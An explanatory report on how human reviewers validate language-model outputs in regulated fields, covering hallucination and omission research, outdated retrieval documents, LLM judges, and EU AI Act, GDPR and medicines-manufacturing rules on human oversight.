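# Human review of language-model outputs in regulated work: making oversight scalable and auditable

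## What is human-in-the-loop validation of language-model outputs?

In human-in-the-loop validation, a language model drafts a text and a qualified person examines it, with the power to change or reject it, before it takes effect. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for such systems, describes how doctors now put clinical questions to chatbots, bankers ask them for credit memos and civil servants ask them for policy notes. A person checks the drafts because they are often good but sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones look much like the good ones.

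### How a model writes, and why fluent text can be false

A language model is a program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) is, given the text so far. It generates an answer by picking a token, appending it to the text, and repeating the process until the answer is complete, with no step that checks whether the answer is true.

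Unlike a database search, which returns nothing when no record matches, a language model returns an answer even when it lacks the knowledge the question requires, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out. Researchers call the resulting falsehoods hallucinations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes them as plausible language with too little grounding in the input, the retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge, and traces the problem through translation and summarisation software that predates chatbots. Models sometimes hedge or decline to answer, but a reviewer cannot reliably judge from an answer's tone how well the evidence supports it.

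In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models hallucinate even with good training data. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. They prove that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. The proof assumes that wrong statements far outnumber right ones (each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones) and that the model's probabilities match its training text reasonably well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so judging them is hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to abstain,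 but most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

The proof covers only models before that later training, and it does not apply to a model that always replies "I don't know." Still, a labelling rule that applies in one country and appears in a few documents is probably more like a birthday than a spelling rule.

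Organisations try to reduce the problem by supplying the facts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a corpus, the set of documents it is allowed to draw on, and passes the best-matching passages to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages, and the reviewer can compare the answer with them. The model still writes in the same way, so it can misstate a passage, drop a condition or add a claim from its training. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis extends to models that search. If the search returns the wrong passage, even an answer faithful to it will be wrong.

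### One answer, from question to approval

A hypothetical drug company sells the same tablets in several countries. Its staff ask about labelling rules using a RAG assistant that draws on laws, agency guidelines and company procedures. A regulatory specialist approves each answer before the person who asked receives it. A packaging planner asks, "Which warnings have to go on the outer carton in Country A and Country B?"

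1. The planner does not say which strength of tablet he means, and the rules may differ by strength. The assistant could ask him. It does not.
2. Country B replaced its 2021 guideline in 2025, but nobody took the old version out of the corpus. It is now a superseded document, one that was valid once and has since lost its force. Whoever maintains the corpus could have caught this long before anyone asked a question.
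3. The search returns the current guideline for Country A and the 2021 guideline for Country B, because the planner's wording happens to match the older text better. A filter on validity dates would have kept the old guideline out.
4. The model lists three warnings for Country A and two for Country B, each with a citation. It adds that Country A accepts cartons in English only, which no passage supports.
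5. The specialist opens both cited documents and finds the warnings just as the draft lists them. She sees that the sentence about English has no citation, looks for support, finds none and deletes it. She does not discover that Country B's 2025 guideline requires a third warning, about driving, because nothing on her screen points to it.
6. She approves the answer. The system stores her name and the time, and the planner orders the cartons.

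The sentence about English was an error of commission, meaning that the output stated something false or unsupported. The missing driving warning was an omission, meaning that the output left out something needed. The two errors often occur together. An answer that presents two warnings as the full list is false as well as incomplete. The specialist could test the sentence about English because it was in the output. To catch the omission, she had to already know that a third warning existed or look for it with nothing prompting her to.

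Regulators have encountered such omissions. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that the firm had sold products without process validation, the legally required demonstration that a manufacturing process reliably produces the intended result. The firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it. This is the firm's own account, and the letter does not record what anyone had asked the agent. But a person who relies on a model to learn the rules cannot tell which rule it left out. The FDA told the firm that an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for such work in future.

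Expertise alone does not make a reviewer reliable, because experts are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. The size of that effect may not carry over to drafted text, since a page of prose takes much more checking than a suggested category, but the specialist at the drug company is subject to the same bias. Every citation she opened for Country B matched, and each match gave her a little more reason to stop checking.

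### Checking an answer and validating a system

In regulated industries, "validation" usually means system validation, which is documented testing to show that a whole computerised system is fit for its intended use. The specialist was doing output validation, which is checking one output against its sources and purpose. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats testing a language-model feature as part of an assurance process that runs for the product's whole life, and recommends measures that matter in the field concerned, such as error rates in documentation, over generic language scores.

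PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft European guideline for medicine manufacturers, illustrates what system validation of an AI model involves. (PIC/S is a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates.) The manufacturer describes the intended use in detail, sets pass marks at least as high as the performance of the process that the model will replace, and tests the model on data not used in training. Once the model is in operation, the manufacturer monitors its performance and assesses whether each change requires a new test. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, these rules would accompany a revised Annex 11, which covers the life cycle of computerised systems in general. The draft Annex 22 excludes language models from applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, it makes qualified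 staff responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose.

Suppose the drug company tested its labelling assistant on 200 questions and was satisfied with the score. If it ran the test before Country B issued its new guideline, the score doesn't show whether the assistant can answer the planner's question correctly. More generally, Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that suppliers update models and users change the corpus, so the system an inspector saw may differ from the one running a week later. Approving one answer also doesn't make the next one reliable.

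The draft lets validation of the human reviewer make up for some testing of the model. Where a manufacturer has tested a model less, and a person makes the decision with the model's help, PIC/S would have the manufacturer include that person's responsibility in the description of intended use, monitor their training and consistency as for any manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari calls this a trade and thinks the human side is harder, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

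### Before release, across many outputs, and after the fact

People also use "human in the loop" loosely for any arrangement that involves a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes the main variants. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until the person has acted. A human on the loop watches the system run and may step in. A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits. The depth of the work also varies. A doctor may simply accept or reject a suggested level of urgency, or may correct the weight the system gave to each symptom, which is slower and more tiring but more precise.

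For the labelling assistant, the specialist's approval is review before release. The EDPS regards this stage as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Review after the fact happens when an auditor samples last year's answers or someone investigates a misprinted carton. It can lead to a recall or a better procedure, but it is too late to stop the release of the answer under review.

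Monitoring means examining many outputs together, which can reveal errors that no single review would show. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool sorted manufacturing deviations (departures from the approved process) by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool was trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium score when they were missing. This is one consultant's anecdote, without figures, about a tool that classified reports as well as drafting text, but the method is easy to apply elsewhere. If the labelling assistant has cited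 the 2021 guideline in forty answers about Country B, counting citations by document would reveal the old guideline, while forty separate approvals might not.

### What "scalable" and "auditable" mean

Review is scalable if its quality holds as the volume of outputs grows. The main obstacle is reviewers' time. Suppose a proper check of a labelling answer takes ten minutes. One specialist can check 30 answers a day in five hours, but 300 answers would take 50 hours. To clear that queue in an eight-hour day, the specialist could spend only about a minute and a half on each answer, and the cleared queue would look the same as if every answer had been checked properly. Lazaros and colleagues conclude that the basic trade-off in every method they compare involves both the model's accuracy and the human attention available over time.

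In *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025), a study of how experts try to use language models safely, participants treated every output as an unverified draft that needed a full check. One analyst complained, "This isn't improving efficiency; it's just adding to my 'auditing' workload." If checking an output takes as long as writing it, the model saves no time, and reviewers are tempted to check less. A sounder response is to focus review where errors would do the most harm. In its checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses but wants more formal and robust processes for high-risk ones.

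Review is auditable if an outsider, such as an inspector or a court, can verify what the reviewer checked and how well. This requires records of the question, the passages that the search returned, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the approval. It also requires evidence of the reviewer's performance, above all the detection rate, which is the share of defective outputs that the reviewer identifies. The records and the performance evidence are both often missing. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often refers to human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule, and that work on governance does not measure how well the oversight performs.

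A signature shows that a person was present, but not that they found the errors or could have found them. If two specialists each review 1,000 answers, of which 100 are defective, one might find and correct 80 of the defective answers and let 20 go out, while the other corrects only 10 and lets 90 go out. If the company keeps only the final approvals, both leave the same record of 1,000 names and times, and an inspector cannot tell from it which specialist to trust.

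## What do laws and regulators require of the human reviewer?

The human oversight article in the EU's 2024 AI Act applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and it mostly covers what a reviewer must be able to do. A company could follow it closely and still not know which of its reviewers catch errors. Some rules on personal data, medicines and published text go further.

### What the overseer must be able to do

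The Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is, broadly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If the drug company bought its labelling assistant from a software firm, the software firm would be the provider and the drug company would be the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rule as amended to 27 July 2026. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both, and they have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

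- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

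The labelling specialist could do most of this. She could open the sources, delete a sentence or reject the whole answer. But her screen showed no warning that the corpus might contain superseded guidelines. The legal wording leaves room to argue either that she therefore could not understand the system's limitations or that a line in the manual would have been enough.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm every result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately, unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. For other high-risk systems, the article does not specify how many outputs a person must check or how thoroughly.

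Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The central one, quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier's legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures, make sure input data suit the purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise, according to *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, a German engineering association. If the corpus counts as input data, which seems plausible where the deployer maintains it, the drug company would be responsible for removing Country B's old guideline.

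Support may be the most demanding requirement in Article 26(2). A specialist with a minute and a half for each answer may have the training and authority she needs, but she probably lacks the necessary support.

### Which drafting tools count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess that product. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

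Many drafting tools therefore fall outside Article 14. The labelling assistant does, because it answers questions about cartons, which are in none of the eight areas. A law firm's tool for drafting its own court filings also appears to fall outside, since the entry on justice covers systems that assist judicial authorities or are used in alternative dispute resolution. In finance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system that judges a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not one that judges companies from their accounts. The company system stays outside the high-risk category even if the bank also assesses the owner who backs the loan.

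A company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. The Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. If that purpose is on the high-risk list, human oversight is one of the resulting obligations.

The provider can still exempt a listed system if it judges that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or merely prepares for an assessment. Human involvement can help show that the task is this limited, but the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. The provider cannot exempt a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

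Suppose an official in a benefits office uses a language model. If the model only finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, its task could count as preparatory, because it does not evaluate the applicant's case. If it makes the official's finished decision clearer without changing the outcome, it could also qualify. But if it recommends whether to grant the benefit, the Commission does not regard the task as preparatory, even though an official still makes the decision. The same presumably applies to drafting a complete decision. Splitting search and drafting into separate modules would not change this, because the Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

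General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted it. A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing what a tool is for, as a bank probably would if it turned an ordinary chatbot into a system for scoring loan applicants.

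The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Accounts of the timetable differ. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports no formal timetable, but it gives the original closing date of 23 June, so it may predate the extension.

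The high-risk duties have not started. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators acted because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, but they did not tie the new dates to the standards, so companies should not count on another extension. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption does not extend to public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply under the Commission's draft.

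### Why awareness of automation bias may not be enough

Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why Article 14 mentions automation bias and no other bias. They mainly object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias does not match the causes of that bias.

Psychologists link automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for the result and how a screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias occurs in the offices of the deployer, which controls the workload, the working environment and much of the training. Yet only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice.

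Such a notice would have helped the labelling specialist little. Even with "Users may over-rely on this system" above every answer, she could still have found two matching citations for Country B and no sign of a third warning. Validity dates beside the sources might have alerted her, and a shorter queue might have given her time to look further.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose a stricter reading. They argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the provider must check that its measures actually make people aware of automation bias, and the deployer's duty to supply training and support should cover that bias too. This remains an interpretation, since no court will apply these duties before December 2027. VDE goes further and lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure, although Article 14 refers only to remaining aware of it.

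One reason for the law's modest wording is that, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge, research on automation bias in work with AI is unsettled and lawyers disagree about whether legal rules can reduce cognitive biases at all. Another is that stronger measures could push reviewers into algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider eager to comply might express doubt about every output. Reviewers might then reject good outputs, harming the deployer and possibly the person whose application was wrongly refused. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may have accepted this risk because it preferred some human error to handing decisions over to machines.

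The duty is also hard to enforce. A single bad approval does not show that a reviewer over-relied on the machine, since people make mistakes for many reasons. An investigator would need to examine many decisions, or run an experiment that recreated the working conditions, which would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine how the organisation set up the work and check time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

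Even then, people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The deployer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics. A labelling answer is easier to judge, because an inspector can look up whether Country B requires the third warning.

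Exempted systems create another gap. If a provider decides that its system only detects patterns in past decisions, Article 14 does not apply, although the people who use the system may over-rely on it just as much. The exemption requires "proper human review" before the system's findings replace or influence an earlier human assessment, but Laux and Ruschemeier complained in 2025 that nothing defined the reviewer's role or how to verify it. The Commission's 2026 draft supplies part of the definition. Review should be meaningful and comprehensive, the reviewer should weigh the system's result together with what the first assessor considered, and the system should explain discrepancies as well as flag them. The draft describes substantive review adequately but gives an inspector no way to tell whether a particular reviewer did it.

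### An unfinished standard and a Spanish guide

Much of the missing detail could come from harmonised standards, technical documents that translate the Act's general requirements into specific ones. If a high-risk system conforms to such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Ideally, they would have organisations test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for such an expensive rule and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead.

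The relevant standard is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE expects it to cover how oversight relates to risk management, how to build it into a system and what deployers must do. It should also set out what the instructions must tell deployers, including the competence their overseers need. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for the Act, on quality management, and the rest, including prEN 18229-1, are still in development. Since the legal dates are fixed, companies may have to meet Article 14 without a finished standard.

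The most concrete advice so far comes from a non-binding guide to Article 14 by Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025). It proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether reviewers notice them. With an insulin pump, for example, the system might suggest an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor should spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider supplies this function, and the deployer uses it before release and in training.

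AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a false dose in live use could reach a patient. This restriction is sensible, but it limits what the results can show, because a doctor who knows she is in a training session may read more carefully than she does at the end of a long shift.

For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high. It discourages systems that act first and let a person reverse the action later, because the harm may be hard to undo. But AESIA also concedes that human intervention in every action is often impossible at high volumes. The guide does not resolve this conflict, and a deployer that follows the recommendation without enough staff may end up with symbolic review. The guide also asks for training plans that include an assessment of what people have learned.

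### Rules on personal data, medicines and published text

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies. It prohibits fully automated decisions based on personal data, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. A human signature may not be enough to take a decision outside this rule. In its SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German company's credit scores, the Court of Justice considered whether the final loan decision rested decisively on the automated score, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain. If it did, the decision could count as automated even though the person responsible had real power to depart from the score.

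Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what reviewers are able to do, whereas the Court in this case looked at the whole process of granting a loan. If a bank's staff may reject any score but in practice follow nearly all of them, that power may not protect the bank. European data protection authorities have suggested that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could ensure compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR counts as an automated decision. They add that nobody has settled how much human involvement is enough, and that an outsider can almost never prove that a person really made the decision.

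In medicines manufacturing, the draft Annex 22 comes closer to regulating the reviewer's performance, because it would have some manufacturers monitor reviewers' consistency. A reviewer can still be consistently wrong, like a specialist who overlooks Country B's third warning every time. The FDA told Purolea, the homeopathic drug maker, who must review AI outputs, but that instruction applied only to one firm.

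Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to *Label Me This* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker's analysis of the Commission's final guidelines, the review must include at least a fact-check. An editorial policy that exists only on paper, an automated check or a cursory approval does not count. If AI makes a substantive change after approval, the publisher loses the exemption.

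This rule could affect a health ministry's public advice or a drug company's health claims in an advertisement, though it doesn't cover most other advertising copy. The publisher can skip the review if it labels the text as machine-written, but readers can't tell from the label whether the text is true.

The table compares these rules. None of the binding ones sets a minimum detection rate.

| Rule and status | Who reviews | Competence and authority | Before or after effect | Proof that review works |
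|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; high-risk systems only, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People whom the deployer assigns | Competence, training, authority and support; able to override and stop the system | Oversight during use; no general rule that someone must approve each output first | Oversight must be effective, but the articles set no test |
| AI Act, Article 14(5); remote biometric identification, with exceptions | Two people, separately | Competence, training and authority | Before anyone acts on the match | No test of the reviewers |
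| AESIA's guide; not binding | The deployer's trained staff | Training with an assessment; able to correct or reject outputs | Before, for high-risk uses | Forced errors in testing and training |
| GDPR, Article 22; in force | A person who genuinely takes part in the decision | Power to decide otherwise may not be enough | Before the decision | No settled method; the Court examined the whole process |
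| Draft Annex 22; medicines manufacturing | Qualified staff | Training that the manufacturer monitors | Depends on the risk; staff may have to review every output | Monitoring of consistency where review makes up for less model testing |
| AI Act, Article 50; public-interest text without an AI label, in force | A human reviewer or editor | Someone must hold editorial responsibility | Before publication | Fact-checking is the minimum; a cursory approval does not count |

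## Why can models not reliably tell when an answer is outdated or incomplete?

Language models now answer most multiple-choice questions about drug regulation correctly. *Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) tested four recent models on 11,444 questions about American and Chinese rules, and the models answered 83.2% to 86.4% correctly. All four scored 4.4 to 9.0 percentage points lower on questions that asked them to compare the two countries than on questions about only one. The packaging planner's question about Country A and Country B is closer to a comparison question.

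These scores probably overstate how well a drafting assistant would do. A multiple-choice test lists the right answer, whereas the assistant has to write it and can leave part of it out. All the rules in the set were also valid in December 2025, so the scores don't measure whether a model would detect that a rule had lapsed.

The questions have flaws too, which could push the scores the other way. One DeepSeek model helped draft them from the regulations, and another, which was also one of the four models tested, screened them. Two regulatory experts reviewed 1,432 questions. In a random sample of 500 that had passed the screening, they found 18 with material errors, so a few answers marked wrong may be right. The software that paired American with Chinese provisions also made some odd matches. One question compares American rules on tamper-evident packaging with Chinese rules on handling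 blood plasma, a comparison few packaging planners would ask for.

### Outdated answers

A model learns from text collected up to some date, its knowledge cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no sharp divide at that date between what models know reliably and what they don't know, so reviewers cannot use the cutoff to tell which answers to distrust. The researchers collected more than 20,000 articles about medical guidelines, used a language model to link successive versions of the same guideline, and extracted 721 points on which a newer version differs from an older one. They turned each point into a question with five options: the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

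GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Across the models, accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidance appears in few training documents, while older guidance has accumulated citations for years. If so, a model can be trained on a guideline from shortly before the cutoff and still choose the version it replaced.

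The models did even worse when asked what a named older guideline had recommended. Their accuracy on these questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidance, and some answers fluctuated between neighbouring years with no pattern. This matters to auditors, who have to judge a past decision by the rules in force at the time. Search tools had mixed effects, ranging from a loss of about 3% to a gain of about 14%. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may score higher on the same questions.

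Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy, but it can make answers worse when the retrieved text is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms, each with an official source that carries a date. They count a model as poisoned if it answers correctly on its own but wrongly after reading an outdated document.

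In one experiment on the medical cases, a single outdated document with a neutral heading overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% of those from a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Developers of RAG systems commonly use such instructions to stop a model from adding claims from its training. An instruction like this might have prevented the labelling assistant's invented sentence about English cartons, but it would probably also make the assistant rely more on Country B's 2021 guideline.

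The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they were using what they read, but they also relied too much on outdated documents. Each "document" in these tests was a single line with a year and a recommended approach. A full guideline would contain more clues to its age, though it might also be more persuasive.

Ahmed and colleagues then isolated the effect of the question's date. They used 50 reversals for which official sources showed exactly when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model was given the same question twice, with the same old evidence and two answer options. Only the question's date changed, from before the old recommendation lapsed to after. The score is the share of answers that followed the old recommendation before it lapsed minus the share that did so afterward. A model that ignored the date would score 0, and a model that always switched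 at the right moment would score 1.

Scores were low when the prompt gave only dates. The two large models did far better when the prompt stated when the evidence stopped applying. The large Qwen model then made all 50 switches, whether the prompt stated this in a sentence or in a small table. The large Llama model made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. Smaller models improved less.

A publication date can't replace the boundary, because old documents are often still valid. The Chinese rules that Fu and colleagues used were all in force in December 2025, and they include manufacturing standards from 2010. A model that ignored everything older than five years would miss those standards. Likewise, the year 2021 on Country B's old guideline doesn't show that the guideline has been replaced, and its text need not mention a later version. The model can use the boundary only if someone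 has recorded it with the document.

In a separate experiment, Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified evidence as superseded or uncertain but followed it anyway. A reviewer who sees a caveat about an old source therefore can't assume that the answer reflects that caveat.

### Omissions leave nothing to inspect

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to check than outdated statements, because the answer contains no sentence to compare with a newer source. They are also common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Many organisations hope to catch omissions with an LLM judge, a second language model that assesses the output of the first.

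Models also miss omissions outside medicine. AbsenceBench, a test that Harvey Fu and other researchers published in 2025, gives a model an original document and an edited copy and has it identify what changed. According to Fox and colleagues, models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, depending on the kind of text (F1 combines the share of changes a model finds with the share of its reports that are right). On deletions, their scores fell by an average of 57%. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs pieces of text against each other, relies on matching a "key" that each piece of text supplies, and deleted text supplies none. When the researchers put placeholder markers where text was missing, the models recovered much of the loss. A reviewer can't use this fix, because they would have to find the omission before they could mark it.

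Fox and colleagues tested the harder and more realistic case, in which an LLM judge has the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, but no complete note for comparison. For this they needed pairs of notes that differ in one known fact. Doctors' own notes could not serve as the complete version. The team audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They therefore built the pairs from the transcripts:

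1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing any note, and lists the facts that a complete note should contain. Three further model checks look for unsupported, trivial or missing items.
2. The team repairs the clinician's note so that it agrees with the list. This is the clean note.
3. They delete one fact from a copy of the clean note, or else they add or alter one.
4. A panel of models from different families checks that the edit worked and that the note still reads naturally.

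The fourth step rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, often because the fact remained elsewhere in the note. About a third of the candidate facts appeared in more than one place. The finished set has 500 pairs, 298 with a deleted fact and 202 with an added or altered one. To check the first step, the team ran it on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had listed.

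The eight judge designs cover every combination of three choices. The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It runs once, or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Three changes each helped a little: asking about missing information, scoring on a scale, and running the judge eight times. All three together only brought a judge to 0.63.

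Even that result overstates what the judge can do in practice, where there is no complete version of the note to compare against. When shown single notes, the yes-or-no judges that checked for missing information flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of those without one. The scoring judges raised fewer false alarms but detected almost none of the omissions.

The team tried other remedies. Deleting a line in one judge's prompt that said omissions were not errors made no useful difference. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes. An automated search for better prompts produced gains that disappeared on new consultations. The gap in detection between omissions and other errors remained with a judge from a second model family, although one design detected about a fifth of omissions with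 few false alarms. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, since physicians in one study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

### Checking facts one by one

"Is anything missing?" is hard to answer because it gives the judge nothing specific to look for. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is much easier because the judge can search the note for that fact. Fox and colleagues therefore listed the facts in the transcript and checked each one against the note.

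Two methods, a pipeline and a single prompt, flag notes that may omit facts from the transcript. In the pipeline, one model call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak items and grades the rest by severity, and a third stage decides whether each fact is present in the note. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The single prompt, which came from an automated search, has one model list the facts, check them and give a score. It works only if the model can reason before it answers, and any score below 10 flags the note.

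| Method | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks support only; yes or no, one run | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Judge also checks for missing facts; yes or no, eight runs | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Judge also checks for missing facts; score, eight runs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
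| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound notes that the tool wrongly flags. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked a fact, then at the rates in the table the pipeline would flag about 25 of them along with 24 sound notes, and the single prompt would flag about 37 along with 56 sound notes. Both methods would miss most of the defective notes. They did better on omissions the team graded critical, of which the pipeline caught 40% and the single prompt 59%.

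A flag from the pipeline shows which fact is missing, so the reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole transcript, while the single prompt gives only a number. The pipeline costs about $0.45 a note, compared with about $0.05 for the prompt. It is poor at spotting false additions, because an invented statement doesn't remove any listed fact, so an organisation that used it would need a second judge for those.

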